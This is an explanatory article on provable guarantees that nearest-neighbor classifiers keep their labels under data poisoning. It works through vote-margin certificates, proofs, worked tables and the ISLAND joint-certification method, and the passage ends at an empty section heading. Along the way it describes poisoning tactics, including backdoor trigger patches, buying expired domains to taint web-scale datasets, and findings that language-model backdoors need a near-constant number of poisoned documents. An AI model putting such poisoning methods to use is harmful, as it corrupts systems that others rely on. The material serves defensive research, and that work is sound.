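# Certified robustness of nearest-neighbor classifiers against data poisoning

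## Poisoning, nearest-neighbor voting and what a certificate promises

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new input by finding the most similar examples in its training set and taking a vote among their labels. Evelyn Fix and J. L. Hodges described the method in a 1951 report for the US Air Force, and companies still use it to recommend videos and sort documents. The training data often comes from the web or from users, so outsiders can tamper with it. Data poisoning means changing, adding or removing training examples to make the classifier err. A certificate is a proof that the label of a given input will stay the same as long as the number of poisoned examples does not exceed a stated limit.

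The k-nearest-neighbor classifier (kNN) returns the most common label among the k training examples closest to the input. The radius-nearest-neighbor classifier (rNN) returns the most common label among all training examples within a fixed distance r of the input.

*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) illustrates the method and its weakness with a picture of scattered stars and triangles, plus a square that marks the input to classify. With k = 3, the shapes that vote are those inside a circle around the square just wide enough to hold three. Suppose it holds two stars and a triangle, so the square is classified as a star. If an attacker adds a triangle right beside the square, the circle shrinks to exclude the farthest of the original three shapes. If that shape is a star, the triangles win two to one. In rNN the circle keeps its width, so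 the new triangle enters without pushing out a star, and the vote is tied two to two.

kNN programs usually break ties at random, so a label could change after poisoning by chance alone. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) removes this randomness by ranking the labels in advance and letting the higher-ranked label win a tied vote. When two training examples are equally far from the input, a second ranking determines which one votes. That ranking can be based on a hash, a numerical fingerprint, of each example's contents, so that inserting poisoned examples never changes the order of the clean ones.

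### What an attacker can change

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, classify attackers by whether they may replace training examples, flip labels, add examples, remove examples, or both remove and add them. Flipping a label is a restricted way of replacing an example, so a proof against replacement also covers label flipping. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only the inputs. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, calls these attacks stealthier because each poisoned example still matches its label and so passes an inspection that would catch a flipped label.

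An attacker may also be limited in how much they can alter each example. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an attacker who can change each chosen example only slightly from one who can replace it with an unrelated one. The nearest-neighbor guarantees of Jia and colleagues hold against the second kind of attacker, even one who knows in advance which input matters and uses every change to target it, so they also hold against less informed attackers.

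Unlike a poisoning attack, an evasion attack leaves the training set unchanged and perturbs the input at test time, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a certificate against evasion as a lower bound on the distance from the input to the boundary where the label changes. For poisoning, the certificate is a number of training examples.

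A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes the classifier err only on inputs carrying a chosen pattern, the trigger. The attacker might paste a white square into the corner of some training images and relabel them "truck", hoping the classifier will label any later image with the square "truck" too. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data.

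A poisoning certificate still applies when the input is a triggered image. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) explains that if a classifier built on clean data labels the triggered image correctly, the poisoned one does too, as long as the number of changes to the training data is within the certified limit. But a trigger that hides the important part of the image can cause even the clean classifier to mislabel it, and a guarantee about training data doesn't prevent this.

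### Counting the changes

Write D for the original training set, D* for the poisoned one, and |D| for the number of examples in D. Jia and colleagues define the poisoning size as

S(D, D*) = max(|D|, |D*|) − |D ∩ D*|,

where D ∩ D* holds the examples that the two sets share. This is the smallest number of changes, additions and removals that turns one set into the other. One replacement counts as one.

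Levine and Feizi instead use the symmetric difference, the number of examples that appear in exactly one of the two sets. A replacement counts as two under this measure because it removes one example and adds another. The table starts from a training set of 100 examples.

| What the attacker does | Size of D* | Shared examples | Poisoning size S | Symmetric difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces 3 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 6 |
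| Adds 3 | 103 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes 3 | 97 | 97 | 3 | 3 |
| Removes 2 and adds 5 | 103 | 98 | 5 | 7 |

In the last row, two of the five new examples replace the two missing ones, and the other three are additions. A guarantee of 10 in symmetric difference covers ten insertions but only five replacements, while a guarantee of 10 in poisoning size covers ten of either. Numbers from different papers therefore need converting before anyone compares them.

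### The certificate and certified accuracy

Let M(D, x) be the label that a classifier built on D gives to the input x. A certificate of size e for x is a proof that M(D*, x) = M(D, x) for every D* with S(D, D*) ≤ e. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a number issued with each prediction. For example, the label "star" issued with the number 12 would not change under any 12 replacements. Zero is always valid, so the challenge is to prove larger numbers.

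Trying every possible poisoned training set is infeasible. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) counts about 10^23 ways to remove up to ten examples from a training set of 1,000. An attacker who can also insert arbitrary examples has far more options.

For a whole test set, Jia and colleagues define certified accuracy at poisoning size e as a minimum:

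CA(e) is the minimum, over all D* with S(D, D*) ≤ e, of the fraction of test inputs that the classifier built on D* labels correctly.

CA(0) is ordinary test accuracy, and CA(e) can only fall or stay level as e grows. Nobody can compute the minimum by search, so published certified accuracies are proven lower bounds on it. Rosenfeld (2020) explains in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* that the simplest bound is the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies. Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test inputs correctly, and seven of those nine have certificates of size 5 or more. Then CA(5) is at least 70%. The two correctly labeled inputs without such certificates count as lost, as does the misclassified input, however large its certificate.

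That bound can be too pessimistic, because an attacker who could flip the prediction for either of the two uncertified inputs may not be able to flip both with the same five changes.

An older type of guarantee promises a certain average accuracy on test data drawn from the same source as the clean training data. Rosenfeld objects that this doesn't protect any particular input, because an attacker who wants one loan approved can succeed without changing the average much. Certificates for single inputs provide that protection.

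### Starting from a set that may already be poisoned

The definition so far assumes that the set D is clean and the attack has not yet happened. In practice, the person running the classifier often has only a suspect set D* and no clean copy. The guarantee still applies because the poisoning size is symmetric, with S(D, D*) = S(D*, D).

Suppose a suspect training set differs from the unknown clean set by at most e changes. A certificate of size e computed on the suspect set then covers the clean set too, so the clean set would have produced the same label. This guarantee doesn't require finding the bad examples or reconstructing the good ones.

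Drews and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a training set to which an attacker may have contributed ten points. If removing any ten points leaves the label unchanged, it does not matter which ten were malicious. Li and colleagues also consider only removals, so both guarantees cover an attacker who added examples. A certificate stated in poisoning size also covers training sets in which lost or overwritten examples have been restored, so it applies to an attacker who deleted or altered data as well.

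When read backward, the certificate guarantees only that the suspect set and the clean set give the same label, which is all someone needs to decide whether to trust that label. The guarantee does not extend to every other attack of the same strength, because two poisoned sets that are each e changes from the clean set can be 2e changes from each other.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate does not show that the label is right. Gao and colleagues define the guarantee so that it must hold whether or not the prediction is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of a classifier that answers "negative" to everything, whatever its training data, and so has a valid certificate against an attacker of unlimited strength. kNN comes close to this when k equals the size of the training set. Every input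 then gets the most common label overall, which is very hard to overturn but nearly useless. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions.

Rosenfeld defends the weaker promise of stability for decisions such as loans and parole, where the worry is that somebody forced a particular outcome. He writes of a certified prediction that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." Balcan and colleagues prove that the predicted label is correct for some inputs. Their main results assume that the true labeling rule belongs to a known class. That assumption seems hard to check for messy data such as photographs, whereas stability can be proved without it.

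The value of e is also an open matter. Li and colleagues describe a user who collects data from possibly malicious sources but is confident that at most n examples are bad. The proof assumes the user is right. If the attacker made more changes than the certificate covers, the guarantee no longer holds, and the output doesn't show this.

Whether a small bound on the number of poisoned examples is believable depends on where the data came from. *SAGE* cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired domains that the collection pointed to. For 400 million images, that is 40,000 examples. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 in most of their kNN experiments, and 40,000 well-placed examples would fill a neighborhood of that size eight times over.

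Percentages can also mislead because the number of poisoned examples an attack needs may not grow with the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a backdoor took a nearly constant number of poisoned documents in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). This result does not carry over directly to kNN, but it is a good reason to argue about e as a count and to doubt that a big enough dataset dilutes the poison.

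### Sound, complete, deterministic, probabilistic

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attacker can change. It is complete if it certifies every prediction that no attacker can change. Soundness is essential because a certificate from an unsound method guarantees nothing. Researchers often give up completeness to save computing time.

Drews and colleagues illustrate that trade with a small decision tree, a classifier that sorts inputs by yes-or-no questions. Their training set has 13 points on a number line, each white or black, and the tree asks whether a number is at most 10. Nine points are, seven of them white, so the tree labels the number 5 white. Checking directly whether that label would survive the removal of up to two points means training 92 trees. Their tool instead tracks the range of possible white shares. The best split stays where it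 was, and the white share on the side containing 5 can fall to 5/7 or rise to 1. White keeps its majority across that range, so removing up to two points cannot change the label.

Such ranges include every outcome an attacker could cause, and sometimes outcomes that no attacker could cause. If only the impossible outcomes would change the label, the prediction is robust but the tool cannot certify it. The tool is therefore sound but incomplete, and a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists.

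Evidence of an attack requires falsification, which means finding an actual change to the training set that alters the prediction. The tool by Li and colleagues attempts both certification and falsification, and returns "certified", "falsified" or "unknown". When it returns "falsified", it also lists the suspect examples whose removal changes the label, and a user can check this by rerunning the classifier without them.

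Certificates also differ in whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. The kNN and rNN certificates of Jia and colleagues are deterministic, so they always hold when their assumptions do. Other methods estimate a vote by random sampling, and their certificates hold only with high probability. More samples raise that probability, but as Rosenfeld points out, certainty would take infinitely many. When Jia and colleagues compared kNN with bagging, which trains many classifiers on random subsamples of the data, they allowed bagging a failure probability of 0.001, which is small but still makes its guarantee weaker than a deterministic one.

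### Stored examples and spread-out knowledge

These definitions apply to any classifier, but robustness is unusually easy to prove for nearest neighbors because they store their knowledge as separate examples. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) likens training a neural network to carving knowledge into stone, since the information ends up spread across all the network's weights. The paper describes an image classifier that instead keeps its examples in a database and votes among the nearest ones. Adding 64 new classes changed its accuracy on the original 1,000 by at most 0.04%. The added examples weren't poisoned, but the result shows how local the effect of a stored example can be. With k and the distance measure fixed, a changed example can affect an input's label only by entering or leaving its neighborhood, so one can count how many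 such moves it would take to change the label. In a neural network, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts shared weights, so a single poisoned example can influence every parameter and, as Sosnin and colleagues observe, every later prediction. There are no separate votes to count, so a proof has to follow the change through the training process.

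## The vote-margin certificate

Computing a certificate for kNN or rNN takes little more than a subtraction. Let a and b be the labels with the most and second-most votes among the neighbors of an input x, and let s_a and s_b be their vote counts. The vote margin is s_a − s_b. At worst, one poisoned example takes a vote from a and gives one to b, which shrinks the margin by two. So an attacker needs roughly half as many poisoned examples as there are votes in the margin to change the prediction.

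Jia and colleagues make this exact in their first theorem. The label of x stays a for every poisoned training set D* with

S(D, D*) ≤ ⌈(s_a − s_b + I(a > b)) / 2⌉ − 1.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. I(a > b) is 1 if a outranks b, and so wins a tie between them, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 3,100 of the 5,000 neighbors of a handwritten digit vote "7", 900 vote "1", and the rest are spread over other digits. The margin is 2,200, so the certificate is 1,100 if "7" wins ties and 1,099 if it loses them.

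### One changed example, one changed vote

The theorem relies on the claim that e changes to the training set alter at most e votes. This follows directly for rNN because whether a training example lies within distance r of x depends only on that example, so e changes can remove at most e votes and add at most e.

In kNN, a new example close enough to x replaces the farthest neighbor, and deleting a neighbor brings in the next-closest example. Jia and colleagues assert in one sentence that e changes replace at most e neighbors.

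The classifier ranks the training examples by distance from x, breaks ties with a fixed ordering, and counts the votes of the first k. An attacker can remove examples and insert new ones, but the untouched examples keep their relative order. If an untouched example y lost its vote while another untouched example z gained one, y would have ranked ahead of z before the attack and behind z after it, which is impossible because their order doesn't change. So either no untouched example loses its vote, or no untouched example gains one.

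In the first case, the attacker removed or altered every example that lost its vote, so at most e votes are lost. In the second case, the attacker added or altered every example that gained a vote, so at most e votes are gained. Exactly k examples vote both before and after the attack, so the number of lost votes equals the number of gained votes, and in either case both are at most e.

### From votes to the label

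After e changes, a has at least s_a − e votes and b has at most s_b + e, so the margin is at least s_a − s_b − 2e. If a loses ties, the margin must stay above zero, which holds whenever 2e is smaller than the original margin. If a wins ties, a margin of zero is enough, so 2e may equal the original margin. The formula in the theorem gives the largest whole number e that satisfies the relevant condition.

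No third label c can overtake a with fewer changes than b needs. If c starts with fewer votes than b, it has at least one more vote to make up, which cancels any advantage it has in ties. If c and b start with equal votes, b is by definition ranked higher, so c does no better than b in a tie with a.

The tie rule matters only for even margins. A margin of 4 certifies 2 changes if label *a* wins ties and 1 if it loses them, while a margin of 3 certifies 1 change under either rule.

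### Why ties need a fixed ranking

The contradiction about y and z requires the untouched examples to stay in the same order. If the program breaks distance ties at random, that order can change between runs, and the theorem fails.

Suppose k = 7 and the four nearest examples to x are two A's and two B's. Six more examples, three of each label, tie for the last three places because they are all at the same slightly greater distance. If a random draw selects the three A's, the vote is 5 to 2, and the formula certifies one change. Then someone alters a single training example but leaves it far from x. The program draws again and selects the three B's. The vote is now 2 to 5, so the label has changed despite the certificate. Equal distances are common when the features take few values, such as yes-or-no answers or ages in whole years.

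Some programs don't break ties at random. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that when neighbors k and k + 1 are equally far away but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. The proof still holds if the attacker can't reorder the clean examples, and in their experiments Jia and colleagues ranked examples by position in the dataset. But Gao and colleagues consider attackers who can put the whole training set in any order, so ranking by position fails against them. Ranking by a hash of each example's contents still works. Identical copies share a hash, but they also share a label, so it doesn't matter which copy votes. An attacker could search for poisoned examples whose hashes win every tie, but the proof already allows new examples to appear anywhere in the order of neighbors.

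If a program breaks ties randomly instead of by a fixed ranking of the labels, setting I(a > b) to 0 still gives a valid certificate. This assumes that a loses every tie, and it lowers the number of certified changes by at most one.

For the same reason, the certificate requires that feature scaling not depend on the poisoned data. Many programs rescale each feature by its average and spread in the training set before measuring distances. One extreme poisoned example can shift those statistics, which changes every distance and reorders the neighbors. Votes must also count equally. Some versions of kNN weight each vote by the inverse of the distance, so a single example placed almost on top of x outweighs all the others. The certificate also requires that k not depend on the poisoned data, though Li and colleagues can certify a kNN system that tunes k on it.

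### A neighborhood of seven

Let k = 7, and let the neighbors of x, nearest first, have the labels

A A A A A B B,

where A loses ties. The vote is 5 to 2, the margin is 3, and the certificate is ⌈3/2⌉ − 1 = 1. The table gives the votes for A and B after each number of changes, assuming the attacker plays as well as possible. The last column is for rNN with the same seven examples inside the radius.

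| Changes | kNN, replacements or label flips | kNN, insertions only | rNN, insertions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–2 | 5–2 | 5–2 |
| 1 | 4–3 | 5–2 | 5–3 |
| 2 | **3–4** | 5–2 | 5–4 |
| 3 | 2–5 | 4–3 | **5–5** (B wins the tie) |
| 4 | 1–6 | **3–4** | 5–6 |

Bold marks the first vote that A loses. Two label flips are enough, so the certificate of 1 is as large as it can be. The same is true in general, because if the attacker changes one more label from a to b than the certificate covers, b either ties with a and wins the tie or overtakes a. Gao and colleagues prove the matching result for kNN. If the attacker wins all ties, the smallest number of replacements that produces an error on a correctly labeled input is half the margin, rounded up. For replacement, the theorem is therefore complete as well as sound.

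Changing the label here is harder for an attacker who can only insert examples. The best strategy is to place B's right beside x, as Gao and colleagues do in their experiments by adding copies of the target input with the second-most-likely label. The first two insertions each push out the farthest neighbor, which is a B, so the vote stays the same. The third and fourth push out A's, and the label changes at the fourth. The true tolerance for insertions is therefore 3, while the theorem guarantees 1.

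The theorem uses only the vote count and ignores the order of the neighbors, so its bound must hold for every order. If the order were B B A A A A A, nearest first, the count would still be 5 to 2, but inserting two B points close to the test point would push out two A's and change the label. No formula that uses only this count can therefore certify kNN against more than one change, even if the attacker can only insert points. A program that also uses the order can do better. After j insertions, the nearest k − j original neighbors keep their votes, so the program can count those votes, give all j new ones to each rival label in turn, and find the smallest j at which the predicted label a loses.

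For rNN the order makes no difference, because an insertion never pushes out a neighbor. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) use this in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* to roughly double the rNN bound. They count insertions and deletions separately, as the symmetric difference does. Each change shrinks the margin by at most one, so in the example A still wins after any two changes. Part of the gain comes from the change of units, since a replacement is a deletion plus an insertion and a bound of two still covers only one replacement. But the bound does improve against an attacker who only inserts or only deletes.

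Hammoudeh and Lowd also extend the method to predicting numbers. Their kNN predicts the median of the neighbors' values instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose the five nearest values are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the user wants a guarantee that the prediction stays at or below 5.4. The median is 4. Replacing the 2 with a huge number raises the median to 5, which is still acceptable, but replacing the 3 as well raises it to 6. The certificate is therefore 1, the same as for a vote of four to one, because only the number of neighbors on each side of the threshold matters.

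### The limit of half of k

Setting k = 1 gives no protection. The single neighbor's label wins by one vote to none, so the formula gives 0 whichever label wins ties, and an attacker who replaces that neighbor can choose the predicted label.

For larger k, the margin is at most k, which happens when the vote is unanimous, so the certificate is at most k/2. With k = 5,000, a unanimous vote gives a certificate of 2,500 changes if the winning label also wins ties and 2,499 if it doesn't. Collecting more training data doesn't raise this limit unless k also increases. A user who wants protection against e poisoned examples needs a k of at least 2e.

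When k is this large, real margins are usually much smaller than a unanimous vote would give. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs in each of its ten classes, so a truck photograph could have 5,000 truck neighbors only if every truck in the training set were closer to it than every image from the other classes.

More data helps if k grows with it. In rNN, the number of voters grows automatically because a denser training set puts more examples inside the same radius. But that number also varies from input to input, and an unusual input may have no training examples within r. The highest-ranked label then wins by default with a certificate of 0, and one inserted example can change the prediction.

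*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on this growth for any method. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to label a particular input accurately. The conjecture is that no defense trained on N examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned ones and still be accurate on that input. If this is true, tolerance can grow at most in proportion to the training set. A kNN classifier can achieve proportional growth if k is a fixed percentage of the training set, but not if k stays constant.

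### From one input to a test set

The second theorem of Jia and colleagues applies the simplest bound on certified accuracy to these certificates. Write e_i* for the certificate of the i-th test input, a_i for its predicted label and y_i for its true label. Then

CA(e) ≥ (number of test inputs with a_i = y_i and e_i* ≥ e) / (number of test inputs).

The proof compares two attackers who can each make e changes. The first must choose a single poisoned training set for the whole test set, while the second can poison the training set differently for each test input. The second can therefore do at least as much damage as the first. A correctly labeled input with a certificate of e or more is still labeled correctly under the second attacker, and so also under the first.

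For kNN, the right-hand side equals the accuracy under the second attacker, because the certificate for each input is exact against replacements. All the slack comes from letting the attacker choose new changes to the training set for each input. Joint guarantees reduce this slack for rNN.

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that certifying an input takes time of the same order as labeling it, which can require scanning the whole training set to find the neighbors. Certification requires no retraining and no choice of e in advance. One pass over the test set gives every e_i*, and the share of correctly labeled inputs with e_i* ≥ e can then be plotted for all e.

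### Measurements on digits and photographs

Jia and colleagues tested both classifiers on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They didn't compare raw pixels. They first converted each image into a histogram of oriented gradients, which records how strongly the edges in each small patch of the image run in each direction. They then measured ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of features. The conversion is a fixed recipe with nothing learned from data, so a poisoned training set can't affect it. Earlier work had taken features from a pre-trained network, and Jia and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments because somebody might have poisoned the network too. (They tried features from the network CLIP separately.)

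The default settings were k = 5,000 on both datasets, r = 4 on MNIST and r = 20 on CIFAR-10. Jia and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy for k = 1,000 and 3,000, for two smaller radii on MNIST, and for one smaller and one larger radius on CIFAR-10. In every plot, a smaller k or r gives better accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy drops faster as the poisoning size grows.

A hypothetical example shows how one value of k can have both effects. Suppose an image gets 800 votes for its true label and 100 for the runner-up at k = 1,000, and 2,500 and 1,100 at k = 5,000. The true label's share drops from 80% to 50% because the wider neighborhood includes less similar images. But the margin doubles from 700 to 1,400, and the certificate rises from 349 to 699 if the true label loses ties. A second image, near the border between two classes, gets 450 votes for its true label and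 400 for the runner-up at k = 1,000. At k = 5,000 it gets 1,500 and 1,700, so the classifier mislabels it. The larger k therefore lowers the start of the curve because of images like the second, but keeps its tail higher because of images like the first.

The k/2 limit also caps the poisoning size at which each kNN curve can stay above zero. Certified accuracy is zero from poisoning size 501 onward with k = 1,000, and from 1,501 onward with k = 3,000. The best k therefore depends on how many poisoned examples the user fears. A user worried about 50 has little reason to accept the loss of accuracy at k = 5,000, but one worried about 1,000 can't use k = 1,000.

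The plots run to a poisoning size of 3,000 on MNIST but only to 800 on CIFAR-10, presumably because so little can be certified beyond that. Photographs of the same kind of object vary far more than drawings of the same digit, and edge histograms group them poorly, so the vote margins are small. The theorem's guarantee depends on these margins, which the theorem can't increase.

Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off on MNIST, using all 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. As k grew, accuracy without poisoning fell slightly, while the average number of replacements or insertions needed to cause an error rose almost in proportion to k. Removals were much less effective. With large k, accuracy stayed at around 80% when the attacker could choose a different 100 training examples (about 0.17% of the training set) to replace for each test image. With k below 200, that many replacements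 could have caused an error on any image.

### Inputs that carry a trigger

The certificate for an image with a backdoor trigger uses the votes of the triggered image's nearest neighbors, because the trigger changes the image's features and may change its neighbors.

Suppose an attacker pastes a white square onto 200 training images and relabels them "truck". These images share the square with any triggered test image, so they may well be among its nearest neighbors. The theorem already covers the worst case, in which all 200 vote "truck". If "ship" wins by 900 votes on a triggered photograph of a ship under the clean training set, the certificate is at least 449, so the 200 poisoned images can't change the prediction to "truck".

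This helps only if the clean classifier labels the triggered image correctly. Jia and colleagues checked this by adding the trigger to the test images and applying their second theorem to them. Their trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, 5 × 5 pixels on MNIST and 10 × 10 on CIFAR-10, or about 3% and 10% of the image. Certified accuracy was close to that for clean test images at the same poisoning size because, they explain, the square didn't affect the labels a clean classifier gives. The result holds for small squares in a corner, and larger or more central triggers would need to be measured separately.

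A user can compute the certificate for an incoming image by counting its neighbors' votes, even if the training set is suspect and the user doesn't know whether the image carries a trigger. If the label "truck" wins by 100 votes and would lose a tie, the certificate is 49. A user who fears 200 poisoned examples then has no proof that a clean training set would have given the same label, and can have a person check the image.

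A stronger certificate would prove that the triggered image gets the same label as the original image without the trigger. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify this by treating the training set and the test input as one object that the attacker corrupts together. Their guarantee requires separate limits on the number of altered training examples, the size of the changes to their features and labels, and the size of the trigger. It also assumes that the attacker can replace training examples but not add or remove any. Rose and Oprea describe the nearest-neighbor certificates of Jia and colleagues as a defense against label flipping, though these certificates also cover arbitrary replacements, insertions and deletions. But the vote-margin theorem does not account for changes to the test input x, and a large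 enough change to x can replace its whole neighborhood at once.

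## Certifying a whole test set against one attacker

The simplest bound on certified accuracy lets the attacker change the training data differently for each test input. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, argue for certifying test inputs together, because users normally train a model once and a real attacker can make only one set of changes.

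The simple bound can be far below the true certified accuracy. Suppose rNN labels ten test inputs correctly, each with a margin of 9 and a predicted label that loses ties, and no point lies within r of two of the inputs. Each certificate is 4, so at a poisoning size of 5 the simple bound on certified accuracy is zero. But five changes can remove at most five votes and add at most five, and flipping one input takes nine of these ten vote changes. The attacker can therefore flip only one input, so the true certified accuracy is 90%.

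Real test inputs often share neighbors, so a useful bound can't depend on the inputs being far apart. Jia and colleagues found a bound for rNN that uses the predicted labels instead.

### One removal hurts one label

An inserted example can hurt many inputs at once, because it may lie within r of all of them and vote for the runner-up in each. Removing an example does less damage, because the example had only one label and its removal hurts only inputs with that predicted label. In a group of inputs whose predicted labels all differ, each removal hurts at most one input.

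The third theorem of Jia and colleagues turns this into a bound. Take a group of m such inputs and a budget of e changes. For each correctly labeled input x_i, with winner a_i and runner-up b_i, let

R_i = max(s_a_i − s_b_i − e + I(a_i > b_i), 0),

and let R_i = 0 for each misclassified input. Add up the R_i, smallest first, for as long as the total stays at or below e. If t inputs fit, then the certified accuracy on the group is at least (m − t)/m.

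The proof first bounds the runner-up's final votes by s_b_i + e, since at most e new examples can come within r of x_i. Let e_i be the number of neighbors with label a_i that the attacker removes from around x_i. Insertions never push out a neighbor in rNN, so a_i keeps at least s_a_i − e_i votes. The label can therefore change only if s_a_i − e_i ≤ s_b_i + e, with strict inequality if a_i wins ties. In both cases, rearranging gives e_i ≥ R_i, so R_i is the number of removals the attacker still needs after making the best use of insertions.

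Because the predicted labels differ, no removed example counts toward more than one e_i, so the e_i sum to at most e. The attacker can therefore flip a set of inputs only if their R_i also sum to at most e. Taking inputs in increasing order of R_i gives the largest such set.

Jia and colleagues sort the inputs by margin instead of by R_i. The two orders agree except when inputs have equal margins and only some of them win ties. Some orderings of those inputs can then make the bound too high, so sorting by R_i is safer.

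### Two inputs and three changes

In a small example, the test set has two photographs on a number line, a cat at 0 and a dog at 1. The training set has six cats between −1.5 and −1, six dogs between 2 and 2.5, and one fox at 0.5. With r = 1.5, the cat photograph gets six votes for "cat" and one for "fox", and the dog photograph gets six for "dog" and one for "fox", so both margins are 5. Ties go to "fox".

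Each photograph has a certificate of 2, so neither is certified against three changes. An attacker with that budget can insert three foxes at 0.5, where they count against both photographs, and both votes become 6–4. Removing two cats then ties the first vote at 4–4, and "fox" wins the tie. The dog photograph also needs two removals, so flipping both would take four, one more than the attacker has. At least one photograph therefore keeps its label, and the certified accuracy on the pair is at least 1/2.

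Larger groups can gain more. The table shows the bound for ten correctly labeled inputs with ten different predicted labels and equal margins, under a budget of 1,000 changes. The inputs' labels lose ties.

| Margin of each input | Removals needed per input | Inputs that may fall | Certified separately | Certified jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,100 | 100 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
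| 1,200 | 200 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 2 | 0% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0% | 90% |
| 2,001 | 1,001 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Joint certification helps only when margins lie between e and about 2e. Below that range, insertions alone may flip every input, and above it each input is already certified individually. Within the range, the attacker can always make at least one removal in total, so every group loses at least one input. With two classes, the theorem can therefore certify at most half of these inputs.

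### Why kNN needs a different argument

The proof fails for kNN because an insertion can also take votes away from the winning label. On the same number line with k = 7, the two photographs have the same neighbors as before, and both votes are again 6–1. When the attacker inserts three foxes at 0.5, they push three cats out of one neighborhood and three dogs out of the other. Both votes become 3–4, and both photographs are now labeled "fox". The attacker has changed both labels with three insertions and no removals, which the bound rules out for rNN.

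Jia and colleagues trace the problem to the inequality s_a* ≥ s_a − e_i, where s_a* is the winner's vote count after the attack. The inequality can fail in kNN because inserting an example, or replacing one with an example closer to the input, can push out an untouched neighbor. The winner can then lose a vote that the attacker never removed from the training set. If the attacker can only flip labels or delete examples, untouched neighbors stay in place, so the inequality holds and the same grouping works for kNN.

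### Dividing the test set with ISLAND

Jia and colleagues divide the test set into groups, apply the theorem to each group and add up the numbers of certified inputs. Any division works if the inputs within each group all have different predicted labels. The attacker still gets a fresh budget for each group, but there are fewer groups than inputs.

The simplest method forms the groups at random. It wastes places, since a group has room for only one input per label. An input that no group can save may take the place of one that would have benefited. The ISLAND method, short for "Isolation and Division", avoids this in four steps for a given e:

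1. Set aside every input that is misclassified or has R_i = 0. Each forms its own group and counts as lost.
2. Set aside every correctly labeled input whose own certificate is at least e. Each forms its own group and counts as safe.
3. From the remaining inputs, take the one with the largest R_i for each predicted label, and make these a group. Skip any label that has no inputs left.
4. Repeat the third step until no inputs remain.

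Putting the strongest inputs together often helps. Suppose e = 1,000 and two cats and two dogs remain. One cat and one dog each need 600 removals to flip, and the other two inputs each need 100. ISLAND pairs the two stronger inputs, and because flipping both would take 1,200 removals, it saves one input. Pairing each stronger input with a weaker one saves none, because 700 removals flip both inputs in a pair.

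But ISLAND doesn't always find the best division. If the needs are 900 and 200 instead, it again saves one input, while mixed pairs save two because each pair would take 1,100 removals. Every permitted division gives a valid bound, so a user can try several and keep the highest. Jia and colleagues list better grouping methods as future work.

On MNIST, joint certification improved the certified accuracy of rNN by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned examples, with r = 4. ISLAND also did better than random groups. Jia and colleagues credit joint certification for rNN's lead over kNN at large poisoning sizes. Joint certification adds little computation, since it uses the same vote counts as the separate certificates and requires only sorting.

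The bound is still pessimistic. If all 10,000 inputs of a ten-class test set need grouping, there are at least 1,000 groups, and the attacker gets the full budget in each. The theorem also assumes that every inserted example lies near every input in the group, even when the inputs are far apart.

### How much separate certificates overstate an attack

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, measured the overstatement for bagging. They wrote the attacker's choice as an integer program, an optimization problem over yes-or-no decisions, and asked how many predictions one attacker could change at once. On a two-class dataset called Electricity, they trained 20 classifiers and used a hash to decide which examples each one received. Separate certificates left 142 of 10,000 predictions unprotected against a single insertion or deletion. The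 joint calculation showed that no such attack could change more than 85 of them.

The joint calculation's advantage can shrink as the attacker's budget grows. On Bank, another two-class dataset, it cut the separate certificates' count of changed predictions by 30% when the attacker could affect one of the 20 classifiers, but by only about 5% when the attacker could affect five. Chen and colleagues explain that a larger budget allows so many attacks that one is likely to flip most of the vulnerable predictions together.

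Their integer program is hard to solve for large problems, so they too split the test set into groups. On CIFAR-10 with 50 classifiers, at the smallest budget they tested, separate certificates protected 8,221 of 10,000 predictions. The solver ran out of time on the whole test set and could prove only 8,393. Small groups raised the number to 8,694, even though they give the attacker a fresh budget for each group, because the smaller problems were easier to solve.

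### Finding the best attack on kNN

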